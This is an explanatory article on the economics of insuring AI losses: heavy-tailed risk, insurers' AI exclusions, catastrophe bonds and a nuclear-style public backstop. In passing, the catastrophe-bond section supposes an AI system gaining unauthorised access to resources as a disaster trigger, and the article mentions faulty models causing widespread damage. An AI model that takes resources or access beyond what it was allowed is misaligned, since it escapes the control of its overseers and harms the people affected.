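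Pooling can still increase risk when each loss has a high cap. Capping each of n losses at H does not change the chance that their average exceeds x, for any x up to H/n, because a single loss at the cap pushes the average above x. With 100 losses and a cap of 1,000,000, pooling therefore still raises the chance of exceeding every threshold from just above the minimum loss to 10,000, though it makes an average close to 1,000,000 almost impossible.

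A low limit restores the usual benefit of pooling. Suppose an insurer pays at most 100 per loss and a = 0.7. The mean payment is 10.9, and the average over 10,000 independent losses has a standard deviation of 0.22, or 2% of the mean. About 4% of losses exceed the limit, and the policyholders bear the excess. Limits don't solve the problem of shared failures, though. If one faulty model causes all 10,000 customers to claim the full 100, the insurer pays nine times what it expected.

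In the 2024 paper's market model, companies that already hold infinite-mean losses don't share them with one another. But they can pass losses to outsiders who tolerate more risk, and both sides can gain. This is a theoretical reason to look beyond insurers, to bond investors or the state, to cover the highest layers of AI risk.

### Exclusions and limits in 2026

Insurers have begun to respond to the uncertainty by excluding AI from ordinary policies. An exclusion makes the insurer's expected payment zero whatever the tail index, and leaves the whole loss with the customer. Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in this "silent" cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry dismiss warnings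 about silent cover as part of a campaign to sell new products.

In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard US policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers worry that such claims could accumulate. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

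*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers had filed for AI exclusions. It also cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. One insurer's wording bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an accusation alone. Insurers that file for an exclusion may not use it, however. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to exercise it.

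Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but with limits of $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to about $300 million in cover. These limits make the expected payment finite, but the price still depends on the tail. For losses with a minimum of $1,000 and a limit of $50 million, the expected payment per incident is about $7,600 if a = 1.1 and $83,000 if a = 0.7. Lowering the limit to $1 million reduces the ratio between the two from about 11 to four.

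Contracts between AI developers and their customers also limit liability. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although CSIS notes an exception for intellectual property claims. A small company that paid $10,000 for a model could therefore recover only $10,000 after a much larger loss, and many small companies have no AI insurance to cover the rest.

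### Anthropic's disclosure

In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports the prospectus's warning that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

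Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they have a reason to include remote ones. The reported warnings give neither a probability nor a dollar amount, so an analyst can't use them to estimate expected loss. They are better evidence about who would pay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance didn't cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the company has promised some indemnities without a cap. Losses above its insurance would fall first on shareholders and then, if the company ran out of money, on victims.

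### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond transfers a layer of risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes one for AI. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it as collateral, and the AI developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurs, some or all of the collateral goes towards paying for the damage, and the investors lose that money.

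Investors can't lose more than the collateral. If the disaster always releases the full amount, they need to estimate only its probability, not the tail index. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and adds four to six times that as compensation for uncertainty, for a total yearly cost of 10–14%. Ignoring interest on the collateral, investors would still break even if the true expected loss were five to seven times the assumed one. But the 2% is a guess, and at 8% the same formula would give a yearly cost of 40–56%, which few developers would pay.

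Under the proposal, five developers could together pay an estimated $50 million a year, enough to support $350–500 million of collateral. Even $500 million is only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

Defining the disaster that triggers payment is also difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but it might occur without much damage or fail to occur in a real disaster. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, but this weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. An AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time, a risk that hurricane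 bonds largely avoid.

### A public backstop modelled on nuclear liability

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. Trout and colleagues describe a first layer of about $500 million from private insurers, a second of about $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, and government cover above that. They propose a similar structure for AI catastrophes.

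The tail index strongly affects how such a scheme divides the expected cost. The table assumes that the damage from each catastrophe follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100 million and a maximum of $1 trillion.

| Expected cost per catastrophe | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500 million (insurers) | $211 million | $249 million | $307 million |
| Next $13 billion (AI industry) | $72 million | $239 million | $912 million |
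| From $13.5 billion to $1 trillion (government) | $15 million | $214 million | $3.8 billion |
| Government's share | 5% | 31% | 76% |

The insurers' expected cost varies by less than half across the three columns, so they can price their layer. The government's expected cost rises about 250-fold because taxpayers would cover the layer that depends most on an unknown tail.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, sets out the legal side of the nuclear model. AI developers alone would be liable for catastrophes, without proof of fault, and the law would cap their liability and require them to insure it. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a legal cap well above the company's assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would increase the amount at stake and need not weaken the incentive to be careful. Trout argues that raising the cap far beyond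 about $200 billion would mostly make developers less active rather than more careful.

The comparison with nuclear power has weaknesses. As CSIS points out, US law covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies across industries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

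### The cases for private and state cover

Supporters of private cover argue that insurers reduce risk because their own money is at stake. Insurers can charge careless customers more, inspect their systems and refuse to renew. The main insurer of US nuclear liability, for example, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated AI market to develop as cyber insurance did, and argue that existing policies already pay some claims. Trout and colleagues believe private insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

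Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Trout's argument that AI insurers would do better depends on compulsory insurance and a pool with little competition. Neither exists for AI, so the current market resembles cyber insurance more than nuclear insurance.

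The argument for state cover starts from a government's ability to borrow and tax after a disaster, which lets it pay losses that would bankrupt an insurer. It may also end up paying without a formal scheme. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a rescue requires a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and an industry the government considers too important to let fail, and that AI companies may take more risk if they expect to be rescued. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the state act openly as insurer of last resort and charge developers risk-based fees, so that they would pay for protection they might otherwise receive free.

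A risk-based fee requires an estimate of the government's expected cost, which varies 250-fold in the table. If the fee is too low, the scheme subsidises the riskiest developers. Trout and colleagues report that Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue, but a scheme that insures very rare disasters will usually show a profit until one occurs.

CSIS, in a paper sponsored by an organisation that promotes independent checks of AI systems, recommends preparing a backstop now and introducing it in stages as loss data arrive. It argues that a backstop that never paid out would cost nothing. But the guarantee would have value even if it never paid out, and it could encourage risk-taking from the day it took effect. More loss data would help price the insurers' layer within a few years, but the government's layer starts at $13.5 billion, and losses that large are too rare to provide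 enough data to estimate its cost in any plausible period. Legislators would have to set the fee by judgement and decide openly how much of the damage above any limit victims should bear.
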